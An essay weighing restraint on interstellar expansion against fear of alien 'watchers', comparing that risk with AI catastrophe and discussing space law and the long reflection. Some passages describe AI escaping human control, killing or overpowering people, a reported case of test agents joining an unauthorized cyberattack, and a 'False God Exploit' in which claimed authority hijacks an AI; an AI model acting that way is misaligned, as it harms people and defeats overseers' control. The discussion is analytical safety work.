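Delaying expansion resembles silence, because it gives up little and leaves the choice open, but abandoning expansion for good could mean losing most of humanity's future. The reasons for staying silent don't justify so large a loss, and METI's critics don't claim they do. They don't ask anyone to switch off the radars that look for dangerous asteroids, although those beams are among the most detectable signals humanity produces. Gertz wants only to mute them at certain moments. Haqq-Misra and colleagues likewise assume that ordinary radio is too valuable to give up over an unknown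 danger from aliens.

The case for consultation carries over better. Gertz's complaint that a few people are committing everyone to an irreversible act doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, and it applies more strongly to someone who launches machines that could fill the Galaxy. It would still apply if the Galaxy were empty, because the launch would determine who used its resources and for what.

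But calls for consultation have not restrained METI. The 2015 statement had famous signatories and asked only for a discussion before anyone transmitted, yet METI International sent its message two years later without one. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think a ban on every transmission would be impossible to enforce. The first self-replicating probes should be easier to control than a rented transmitter, since few organizations could build them. A voluntary principle would probably still fail, because a single launch would undo everyone else's restraint.

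## Should the risk change what AI alignment works on?

An AI might launch self-replicating probes without anyone's permission. Alignment researchers could respond to the risk of retaliation by giving AI systems goals that limited resources can satisfy, or by training them to respect the norms of older civilizations. They could also argue for building advanced AI more slowly or more quickly, or stop working on alignment and study the Fermi paradox instead. Each response could take effort away from the more familiar danger that AI itself will kill or overpower people.

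### The danger from AI itself

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about that danger since 2016. It collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%.

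The illustrative range for the chance of retaliation that restraint would prevent is 1 to 50 in a million. Lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% reduces that risk by 100 in a million. If the two losses are equally bad, this reduction does twice as much good as eliminating the retaliation risk at the top of its range, and 100 times as much as eliminating it at the bottom.

The 10% is also a judgement, and AI Impacts warns that even experts may be inaccurate about an unprecedented risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that people are randomly assigned one of three versions of the question, and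 that in 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%. Using several versions gives some protection against odd wording, but it doesn't correct for sceptics who refuse to answer.

Nonresponse could skew the results a great deal, since only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited to the latest survey replied. Of those who replied, 1,489 answered some version of the question about extinction, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Even if everyone else invited would have answered zero, the overall mean would be about 1.4%, more than 250 times the top of the range for watchers.

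AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Some of those researchers are at least as worried as its respondents. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both chose to speak out, so their estimates are weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

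A new researcher can sometimes do more good working on a much smaller danger if hardly anyone else is working on it. Suppose each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of a danger, so a newcomer's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of people already there. If 1,000 people work on alignment and one works on retaliation, the newcomer would remove about 1,000 times as large a share of the danger from watchers as of the danger from AI. But a 10% danger from AI is 2,000 times as large as a 50-in-a-million danger from watchers, so the newcomer would still do twice as much good in alignment. At the bottom of the range for watchers, the newcomer would do 100 times as much good in alignment.

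At the top of the range, and with 2,000 people in alignment, the first specialist in retaliation would have as much effect as one more alignment researcher. Neglect is therefore a serious argument for having somebody think about retaliation, but a poor one for having many people do so, because a second specialist would have only about half the effect of the first. The argument also depends on effort being equally productive in both fields. Alignment researchers can test a method on an actual AI system, but nobody can run such a test on watchers.

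The comparison is closest for someone who, like Vinding, thinks people have seen truly unusual craft. The top of the range for the risk from watchers then rises to about 0.8%. Alignment research would have to eliminate about a twelfth of the 10% risk the median researcher estimates to do as much good as removing a danger of that size. Alignment research might not achieve that, but precautions against watchers would probably not remove all of the danger from them either.

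### If nobody is left to punish

These comparisons treat retaliation as costing humanity everything, but how much it could cost depends on what the AI has already done.

| What has happened before the strike | What a strike on Earth could still take | What could have helped beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| People control the AI and have chosen to expand | The whole human future | A different decision about expansion |
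| The AI has seized control and expanded, but people survive | The survivors and whatever future they had left | Keeping control of the AI, or giving it goals that don't require expansion |
| The AI has killed everyone and expanded | Nothing more from humans, but perhaps animals or conscious machines | Preventing the AI catastrophe |

AI Impacts' question combines extinction with loss of power, so its 10% can't be divided between the last two rows. Whether humans go extinct or lose power, a treaty against launching probes would be useless, because an AI that has escaped human control has no reason to obey it. Any policy of restraint therefore requires keeping control of AI, which alignment researchers are already working on.

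The reasons for that work include observed events. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an unauthorized attack on the company Hugging Face.

Successful alignment would leave more people alive for watchers to punish. But on the illustrative figures, the chance that watchers would punish an expanding humanity is at most 1 in 10,000, so this risk reduces the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe by at most one ten-thousandth.

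If other beings matter, a strike after human extinction could be good or bad. It might kill surviving animals, or conscious machines that had done nothing wrong. It might also stop the AI that killed us from destroying other civilizations, which the universalists described by Baum and colleagues would want. A person who values every civilization equally could even hope that someone would stop the AI.

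For that person, the harm a misaligned AI might do to aliens is a stronger reason to work on alignment than the fear of punishment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI escapes human control, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an escaped AI destroys one other civilization. The expected loss is 100 millionths of a civilization, twice the top of the range for retaliation. Both probabilities are guesses, but they show that the harm to aliens could easily matter more than the harm aliens might do in return.

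### Goals that limited resources can satisfy

Bostrom calls a goal *resource-satiable* if limited resources can satisfy it almost completely. He thinks the cosmic host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants, and that satiable goals would help make the AI cooperative.

To see why, imagine two AIs that each control the Solar System and could try to take all 100 billion stars in the Galaxy. An AI that tries loses everything if the attempt provokes somebody and fails. The first AI values every star equally, so it should try if its chance of success is above 1 in 100 billion. The second values *x* stars at *x* ÷ (*x* + 0.01), which can never exceed 1. The Solar System alone gives it 99% of the most value it could get, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%.

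The second AI might still expand to protect what it has. If it thought there was a 5% chance of losing the Solar System by staying home, it should try for the Galaxy at any chance of success above about 94%. If it thought the chance of losing the Solar System was 50%, the threshold would fall to just under 50%. A satiable goal therefore restrains an AI much less when it thinks the Solar System is at high risk, and a belief in hostile watchers could lead it to think so.

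An AI content with one star would pose little threat to a civilization 1,000 light years away, but if that star is the Sun, the AI could still kill everyone on Earth. For people to be safe, it would have to be satisfied with far less, perhaps the output of a single data centre. It would then have little to gain from seizing the rest of the planet, and people could easily give it what it wanted.

Ordinary alignment reasons therefore already favour satiable goals, and a stricter kind than watchers would need. Bostrom suggests that giving a superintelligence a highly satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. If so, such goals would be a useful fallback in case full alignment failed. But researchers who pursued them instead of full alignment might produce an AI that wanted very little and didn't care whom it hurt to get it. Fear of watchers makes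 that mistake more tempting, because such an AI would satisfy them.

### Training AI to respect cosmic norms

A more ambitious proposal is to train AI to follow whatever norms the cosmic host has. Much of what Bostrom hopes for in a good cosmic citizen, such as modesty, lawfulness and a willingness to cooperate, would also make an AI safer for people. The proposal is distinctive because the AI would sometimes put the host's wishes ahead of human ones.

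This requires several assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Advanced civilizations have to be rational in a way that lets us reason about them. They have to be able to coordinate over enormous distances, perhaps without ever making contact. They need stable preferences about the universe at large, and those preferences have to give humanity a moral or prudential reason to comply. Finally, a superintelligent AI has to be able to discover those preferences.

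If each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 33% chance that all five are true. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. The last assumption may be the weakest. An AI could reason about what other civilizations would probably agree on, but reasoning alone can't establish that they exist or have agreed on anything.

In March 2026, the LessWrong post *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* reported tests of whether a document of written principles, which it calls a *constitution*, can move today's language models towards cosmic norms. The process started with a 37-clause imitation of the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Language models playing six ethical delegates proposed amendments to each clause, and another step combined these into a single document. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*,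 lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a delegate from the Kyoto School of philosophy and one representing the cosmic host.

The main comparison used two of the resulting constitutions, one written with 10% credence in the host and the other with 90%. Both drew on *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. The experimenter put a constitution in the model's prompt and presented 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. For each dilemma, the model had to choose one of three answers, which prioritized human welfare, reducing suffering and cosmic norms respectively.

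Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. With the 90% constitution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards cosmic norms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved away from them.

Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only general advice about choosing policies that similar agents could all adopt. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often three models chose the cosmic answer.

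| Model | With the 90% constitution | With only the advice on choosing policies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

These models may have been responding to the reasoning about cooperation and not just to talk of aliens. But the 90% constitution also contained a strict rule, absent from the shorter one, that preventing severe suffering comes first. In one dilemma, a machine that helped civilizations coordinate made trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that had chosen the cosmic answer without a constitution switched to preventing suffering when given the 90% constitution, and their answers cited that rule. Removing the rule could therefore explain part of the difference in the table.

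The most useful result for alignment is that, with the 90% constitution, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the human-welfare answer 18 percentage points less often. It chose the answer about suffering 15 points more often and the cosmic one only 4 points more often. The constitution was meant to make the model serve the cosmic host, but it mostly made the model give less priority to people. If a similar effect appeared in a powerful AI, people would be worse off for the sake of a host that may not exist.

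The tests are too small to show that it would. Most used three runs, so each percentage is based on about 90 answers, and Opus 4.6's 3-point shift is a change in about three answers. Language models wrote both the constitutions and the dilemmas, and the dilemmas deliberately set human welfare against cosmic norms. A prompt may also influence a model much less than training on the same principles would. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and its successor favored cosmic norms less, with or without the 90% constitution.

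The experimenter also had models discuss Bostrom's paper at length. They tended to recommend that humanity send no messages and avoid aggressive expansion. This isn't independent evidence that restraint is wise, since the models learned from human writing that includes the Dark Forest argument. But their warning about deference deserves attention. If an AI defers to a cosmic host, anyone who can persuade it that they speak for the host can control it. A Gemini model called this the "False God Exploit". Training an AI to obey unseen authorities would create the kind of loophole that ordinary alignment research tries to close.

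### Building AI faster or slower

Many AI researchers want slower development for reasons unrelated to watchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Against slowing down, Bostrom notes that about 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths.

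If aligned AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points to save as many of the 8 billion people now alive as it lost. Alignment researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a year's delay would lower the risk that much.

The retaliation risk is too small to affect that disagreement much. It amounts to between 8,000 and 400,000 expected deaths. At 60 million deaths a year, that many people die in about 70 minutes to two and a half days. Even if delaying AI removed the entire danger from watchers, on these assumptions avoiding it could not justify a delay longer than about two and a half days.

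Delaying superintelligence would do less harm if the AI would save fewer people, but building it and keeping it in the Solar System would still be a better way to avoid provoking a watcher that objected only to expansion. The cosmic host's preferred timeline is too uncertain to justify speeding up development if that would even slightly increase the danger from misaligned AI.

### Leaving the question to a better judge

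An aligned superintelligence could probably judge the danger from watchers much better than anyone today. Before anything left for another star, it could design better telescopes, search the Solar System and analyze what other civilizations would be likely to do. Humanity might make this part of a *long reflection*, a period for settling large questions before doing anything irreversible.

If so, researchers today need to build an AI that will wait for permission to expand and give honest advice about whether to grant it, which they already aim to do. They don't need to find out whether watchers exist. If the AI's inquiry had a 50% chance of revealing punishers in time, and people acted on what it found, this would remove half of the danger that restraint can avert. It would also halve what work on the problem now could achieve.

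This plan fails if building superintelligence itself provokes an attack, as it might with the hidden machines Turchin imagines, because the answer would come too late. It also fails if someone else launches probes before the inquiry is finished.

Bostrom considers a similar plan, in which humanity keeps its options open until it can hear from the host or understands nearly as much as the host does. He warns that the host would be happy with this only if humanity's successors turned out willing to follow the host's norms. They might not be, because some prudential reasons for following norms depend on ignorance.

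For example, suppose two civilizations will meet and neither knows which will be stronger. A rule that the stronger must spare the weaker would take 1 unit of value from the stronger and save 10 for the weaker. With even odds of being either, each civilization can expect to gain 4.5 units, so both have a selfish reason to accept the rule. Once a civilization learns that it is the stronger, it no longer has that reason, because it would only lose a unit under the rule.

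An AI that studied the sky and concluded that Earth had no powerful neighbours might likewise lose its selfish reason to be considerate to weak ones. This is a good reason to give AI a considerate character from the start, so that its conduct doesn't depend on what it later learns about its strength. It is not a reason to worry more about retaliation, because an AI that found good evidence that there were no watchers should stop fearing them.

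### What a little research could buy

Vinding thinks the possibility of watchers near Earth should mostly count as "weak to modest considerations" in our decisions. He argues that even a 1 in 10,000 chance that they exist would make the subject worth exploring, though it would not necessarily weigh strongly in what we decide. He recommends that at least some people study it, and suggests working out what hidden watchers would be likely to want, looking for patterns in UFO reports, and using advanced sensors where people often report UFOs. He concedes that none of these methods is likely to give a clear answer.

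Research could improve some parts of the estimate more than others. Astronomers and biologists are already studying how common life is, and if they found life on Mars with a separate origin, Vinding's 10% chance that some civilization could have reached Earth should rise. Evidence from Earth could also improve the estimate of the chance that restraint would avert the harm, which depends partly on whether governments could enforce a ban on launches. But until somebody finds an alien civilization, theorists estimating the chance that watchers would punish expansion can only test the assumptions of their game-theory models.

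A direct search for watchers would probably find nothing, and finding nothing would only slightly lower the chance that they are here. Suppose the chance that watchers are near Earth is 1 in 1,000, and that a search would have a 20% chance of detecting them if they were. The search then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding them, and if it finds nothing, the chance that they are near Earth falls only to about 1 in 1,250. The 20% may be too high, because any watchers that have left no trace so far are presumably good at hiding.

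The search could still be worth a modest budget. Suppose a discovery would have a one-in-twenty chance of persuading humanity to hold back when it would otherwise have expanded. The search would then remove 1% of the danger that restraint can avert, saving an expected 80 to 4,000 lives. If each person saved lives another 40 years, that is 3,200 to 160,000 years of life. At Tarsney's figure of 10,000 years of healthy life per $1 million, public health programmes could produce the same benefit for $320,000 to $16 million.

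On these invented figures, spending $1 million on a search is reasonable over most of the range, but spending $100 million is not. If the chance that watchers exist is a thousand times lower, the search is worth between $320 and $16,000, enough to pay one person for between a few hours and a few months. The same $1 million would do more good in alignment if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than one in two million. It would therefore be better to fund the search with money that would otherwise go to astronomy than with money that would go to alignment.

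If watchers were found, people might care less about the distant future. Vinding points out that watchers far stronger than humanity might already have decided how that future will go. Human effort would then do more good for beings who are alive now or will be soon. Alignment research would still be important, because a misaligned AI would kill those people unless the watchers stepped in.

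## Is restraint in expansion advisable anyway?

Humanity could have good reasons to keep away from other stars even if the Galaxy is empty. If those reasons are strong enough, governments should hold back whatever they think about watching civilizations. If they are weak, the case for restraint depends almost entirely on a small chance of retaliation.

### Temporary, conditional and permanent restraint

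Restraint is *temporary* if it ends on a set date, such as an agreement between states to launch nothing beyond the Solar System for 50 years. It is *conditional* if it ends when a particular event happens, such as the signing of a treaty or the completion of a search for watchers, and *permanent* if it never ends. People could settle Mars or mine asteroids under all three, because expansion here means going to other star systems.

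A conditional ban on launches, like a moratorium on messages, may never end if nobody can show that its condition has been met. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years because the Earth belongs to the living. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, recommends similar expiry dates for decisions that people aren't yet wise enough to make, including how to use the resources of space. Major new laws and institutions would lapse unless someone renewed them.

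Forethought's example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating lasting ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The short commitment helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But if a ban on launches has an expiry date, every state knows when to have its probes ready, so the ban could end in a race on the day it lapses.

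### What waiting costs

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" gives the best-known estimate of how much is lost by delaying expansion. It assumes that each star could support 10 billion people and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10 trillion stars. On those assumptions, more than 10 trillion possible lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

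The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), presents this as an argument for hurrying. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, because extinction would lose all of a very long future and a delay only a small part of it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people now often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failed expansion, which is much larger than the loss from delay.

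*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Bostrom calculates that lowering it by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. To see why, suppose humanity would otherwise flourish at a steady rate for *T* years. A delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D* ÷ *T* of the future's value, and lowering the risk by *p* gains a fraction of about *p*. The loss equals the gain when *D* = *p* × *T*. If *T* is a billion years and *p* is 1%, *D* is 10 million years.

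The illustrative range for the risk of retaliation runs from 1 in a million to 5 in 100,000. By the same arithmetic, removing that risk is worth a delay of about 1,000 years at the low end and about 50,000 years at the high end. But this holds only if the delay removes the risk and adds no others. For example, humanity might die out during the delay from something that settlements around other stars would have survived.

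The table shows how quickly that danger shortens the wait. It assumes that waiting would remove the whole retaliation risk.

| Yearly chance of an extinction that expansion would have prevented | Longest worthwhile wait if the retaliation risk is 1 in a million | Longest worthwhile wait if it is 50 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | 50,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 91 years | 4,500 years |
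| 1 in 10,000 | 4 days | 6 months |

With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, waiting 1,000 years to remove a one-in-a-million risk would bring a 9.5% chance of extinction.

The traditional estimate of the chance that an asteroid impact will wipe out humanity is 1 in 100 million per year. The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković uses it in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, although he adds that the largest volcanic eruptions are about twice as likely. If the asteroid estimate is right, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding such an impact for the billion years or so that Earth will remain habitable, but a 99.999% chance of avoiding one for the next thousand years. The danger of staying on one planet is therefore a strong reason to expand eventually, but only a weak reason to do so within the next few centuries.

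The argument that space settlements protect humanity from disaster is even weaker as a reason to settle other stars soon. Settlements on Mars or in orbit around the Sun could survive an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war on Earth. Interstellar settlements would give extra protection only against rarer disasters, such as a neutron star passing through the Solar System. They might not protect against a misaligned AI, which could send ships of its own. So the extra risk from postponing interstellar expansion is probably closer to 1 in 100 million a year than to 1 in 10,000, though someone who expects frequent wars across the whole Solar System could reasonably estimate a higher risk.

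Permanent restraint gives up far more than any of these delays. If welfare adds up across people, as *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* assumes, nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humans in it comes from scenarios in which they colonize space. On Bostrom's figures, humanity would keep one star and lose 10 trillion. If an expanded future would be good, a retaliation risk of 50 in a million is far too small to justify that loss.

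On the view that only people already alive count, humanity has less reason to expand. The Sun could probably supply everything these people want, so they would lose little if humanity never left the solar system, while a strike could kill them. Bostrom cautions that people who lived for billions of years with greatly expanded minds might keep finding uses for more resources. Even so, permanent restraint is much easier to defend on this view than on one that counts everybody who might ever live.

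### A choice that nobody can take back

Suppose a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light, and its senders change their minds ten years later. A radio command to stop would take 990 years to catch up, and it would work only if the probe obeyed. If the probe had paused on the way to build copies, the command would have to reach all of them too.

The senders might also permanently decide what happens to the places their probes reach. Forethought points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, so how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time. If the first probes carry an AI with fixed goals, any mistake in those goals will spread with it.

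This is the main reason for the long reflection, an idea that Toby Ord popularized in *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only then reshape the universe. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a former Oxford research centre, which gives "whether to attempt spreading to the stars" as an example of a decision that should wait. Proposed lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill has suggested.

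On Bostrom's figures, a million years of reflection would take up only 0.1% of a billion-year future. The risk of an asteroid impact or similar disaster during that time would be about 1% if humanity could do nothing to prevent it. The reflection would be worthwhile if it made the rest of the future about 1.1% better. Anyone who thinks people today could be badly wrong about what matters, as people in the past were about slavery, could easily expect a gain of that size.

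Robin Hanson's 2021 post *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* opposes the plan. The most obvious difficulty is enforcement. Somebody would have to stop every state, company and AI from taking irreversible steps, for longer than any government has lasted. A government strong enough to do that might lock in humanity's values itself, which the reflection was supposed to prevent. It might also be reluctant to end the reflection, since it would lose its main reason for having so much power.

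*The Long (Self-)Correction* makes a different criticism, arguing that a lack of time to think isn't humanity's main problem. If people reason badly or want the wrong things, another thousand years of thinking might only entrench those flaws. On this view, people need to find and correct their flaws before they build powerful AI or leave their questions to it.

Both criticisms are weaker against a narrower plan that delays only the launch of probes to other stars. People could go on inventing, arguing, moving to Mars and replacing governments. Enforcing the delay would still take a worldwide authority, but it would inspect rockets rather than halt social and technological change. The plan would protect much less than the full long reflection, because a company or an AI could permanently set humanity's values without launching anything.

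### Wars between settlements

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonizing space would create threats more serious than the ones it is meant to protect people from. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, lists his four main worries:

- Weapons in space could make nuclear war on Earth more likely.
- Building and maintaining large structures in space might require an authoritarian world state.
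- Machines that can steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it.
- A colony on Mars might eventually go to war with Earth.

Deudney accepts that humanity must leave Earth in the very long run, so he proposes restraint for centuries, not forever. But all four dangers arise inside the Solar System. A government that took his advice would first restrict Mars colonies and asteroid steering, and it could still send a small probe to another star. His argument is therefore weak support for the kind of restraint a watcher might care about.

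The philosopher Phil Torres applies similar worries to other stars in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, with a shorter version in Nautilus. Torres assumes that no other civilization is able to colonize the universe, so this argument really does work without watchers. It has four steps:

1. People on separate worlds will change, through natural selection and by redesigning themselves, until they are different species with different ideas.
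2. They will find it hard to judge one another's intentions, so each will arm in self-defence, and its neighbours will take this for preparation to attack.
3. On Earth, a government that can punish both sides may end such a spiral, but no government could work across light years. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and a message confirming its arrival would take another 20 to come back.
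4. Threats of retaliation won't keep the peace either, because a victim with millions of neighbours may not know who attacked, and new weapons might leave nobody to strike back.

Torres concludes that people should put off colonizing space, and "the longer the delay, the better".

Danaher thinks the distances between settlements would make war less likely. Settlements 200 light years apart don't compete for the same resources and hardly ever communicate, while people in a growing population on one planet do both. Ćirković also argues that an attacker would have to haul its forces across interstellar space to fight defenders who could draw on a whole planetary system, when it could instead take one of billions of undefended stars.

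These are good replies to a fear of plunder, but Torres is more worried about settlers who attack because they are afraid. Having empty stars elsewhere wouldn't make them less afraid of a neighbour. They also wouldn't need to conquer anything, since they could use the kind of fast projectile Gertz describes. On the other hand, a civilization spread over several stars could strike back after losing one, so a successful first strike would have to hit them all.

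Ćirković objects that people will diverge on Earth too as they learn to redesign themselves, and will be within easy reach of one another's weapons. If diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would also justify forcing people on Earth to stay alike, which Ćirković finds repugnant. Milligan sees no compelling case against expansion in general, though he thinks every available future carries serious risk.

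Torres's argument is most convincing about timing. A signal can now reach anyone in a fraction of a second, so people can agree on rules much more easily before they leave than afterwards. This supports conditional restraint, in which settlers wait until the rules are agreed. The argument applies less well to an AI that sends out exact copies of itself, because the copies needn't diverge, though they would all share any flaw in the original.

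### Suffering and native life

Vinding (2022) also gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on watching civilizations. *Far From Omelas* compares our world with Ursula Le Guin's fictional city of Omelas, where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Our world contains far more suffering than Omelas, on farms, in fisheries and in the wild, and most of it serves no greater good. On this argument, someone who would walk away from Omelas shouldn't help spread a world like ours to other planets.

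Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* argues that colonization would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control. Its first example is the spread of wild animals, most of which may live short and painful lives. An expansion run by machines needn't involve animals, but it might create many conscious programs, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether they would suffer.

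Concern about suffering is the only reason on this list that could justify permanent restraint, because it challenges the assumption that an expanded future would be good. Suppose expansion leads either to a good future worth *F* or to a bad one worth −*B*, and staying home is worth roughly nothing by comparison. Expansion is then better only if the chance of the bad future is below *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*). That threshold is 50% if *B* equals *F*, and about 9% if *B* is ten times *F*.

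Ćirković replies that counting the misery settlers might create while leaving out the happiness is biased. He adds that wild animals would go on suffering on Earth if humanity stayed home and died out, and that other civilizations might take the resources humanity left and treat their own creatures worse. These points are fair, but they won't persuade anyone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. Most others who share Vinding's concern could get much of what they want from conditional restraint, under which nobody may leave until people know how to settle other worlds without filling them with suffering.

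Native life raises a smaller problem. Space agencies already have *planetary protection* policies to prevent what Milligan calls "forward contamination", the carrying of Earth's microbes to places where scientists might look for life. A self-replicating probe that mined a planet's crust for materials would do much more than contaminate it. Probes could be sent only to lifeless asteroids, but a probe around another star would have to judge for itself what was lifeless, and it could easily miss microbes deep under the ice of a small moon. This is a reason to require a good life detector on board, and perhaps a wide margin around any world with liquid water, but not to leave every lifeless body in the Galaxy alone.

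### Machines that keep copying themselves

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that some dangers could destroy even a civilization that had settled the whole Galaxy. The examples are runaway self-replicating machines, strange matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, and vacuum decay, in which space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light. Each independent settlement is another place where such a disaster could start, even though more settlements would normally make humanity safer.

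Suppose there are 10,000 settlements, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing something that kills everyone. The total risk is about 1% a year, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. JordanStone thinks only a very widespread and effective system of government could prevent this.

A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that settlements could defend themselves against self-replicating machines, and that most of the other disasters depend on doubtful physics. Ćirković likewise says that nobody knows whether the vacuum is unstable. If both are right, the one-in-a-million figure is too high and expansion remains the safer course. Defence against the machines does look possible, since a settled system would have far more resources than a newly arrived probe. But a defender would have to notice the machines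 early, and the machines might first build up in an empty system for thousands of years.

Settlers could also take an AI monitor with them to stop anyone from building such machines, so that nobody would have to wait for orders from Earth. Every ship would need one from the start, because a later ship might never catch up with those that had left without one. This is also a reason to set the rules before the first launch, but once they were in place, there would be much less reason for restraint.

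### Would anyone wait?

All these reasons depend on humanity being able to choose as a group. A state or company may prefer that nobody expand, but still want to go first if somebody is going to expand. Forethought describes a similar problem with slowing down AI, where the United States might slow down while China presses on. It is fairly hopeful about cooperation, because each side would probably find out if the other cheated and could then respond in kind.

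That works for anything the two sides do repeatedly and in plain view, such as building power stations, but less well for an interstellar launch. Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe needs only about half a day's output from a large power station, so a state could hide the launch among ordinary ones. Once the probe was far enough away, no response would bring it back.

Still, launching a slow probe first gives little advantage. At 1% of the speed of light, it takes 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light years away. A rival that waited 900 years and then launched at half the speed of light would arrive 80 years earlier. The pressure to go first becomes serious only when probes approach the speed of light, since nobody could then overtake them. Launching at such speeds, or launching many heavy probes, would take a lot of energy and large machines that other states could see, so governments would have more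 warning of these launches than of less important ones.

The race could begin within the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and Forethought warns that a country or company that captured a large share of it could outgrow all the others without fighting a war. The winner could probably decide alone whether to expand to other stars, so a treaty that covered only interstellar launches might come too late.

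### What space law covers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no rule about self-replicating probes, but it bars states from claiming any part of outer space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying and using it. The ban applies beyond the Solar System, so no state could lawfully annex a planet around another star. States must also authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, avoid harmful contamination, and consult other states before doing anything likely to interfere with those states' activities. None of these duties protects the interests of an alien civilization. The Moon Agreement of 1979 has stricter rules about resources, but it applies only within the Solar System and few states have joined it.

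A self-replicating probe would mine an asteroid and turn the material into more probes without anyone claiming the asteroid. It is hard to say whether that is legal. Milligan notes that the United States and Luxembourg have passed laws supporting a right to extract materials from asteroids, and Forethought says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

Several writers want to settle such questions before anyone has a large stake in the answers. Moorhouse (2022), in *Space governance*, thinks this is an unusually good time to work on them because the rules lag behind private interest in space, but also warns against fixing decisions too early. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests two ways to prepare for the period after AI matches human abilities across the board. People could push for an interpretation of the Outer Space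 Treaty that makes simply seizing resources clearly illegal. Or, if they expect the treaty to break down once those resources become valuable, they could design a fair way of dividing them in advance.

Forethought made more specific proposals in 2025. One is to limit the use of space only if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Another is for any new law or treaty to include a clause making travel beyond the Solar System, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Forethought thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because the officials concerned don't expect rapid expansion into space within the next few decades.

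As an alternative, Forethought suggests allowing trips beyond the Solar System only if inspectors verify that their purpose is scientific. This would prevent a land grab but do little to reduce the risk of retaliation. A probe that copied itself across the Galaxy to study stars would satisfy the inspectors, but to a watcher it might look like one sent to seize them. A better clause would require agreement for any machine that could reproduce itself, whatever its purpose.

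### What the fear of watchers adds

The reasons for restraint that don't depend on watchers mostly support waiting until states have agreed on rules, worked out what they want from expansion and learned to build machines they can control. Once those conditions are met, the same reasons support expansion, or at least no longer oppose it. Waiting for these reasons therefore postpones the risk of retaliation without reducing it, unless people use the time to look for watchers.

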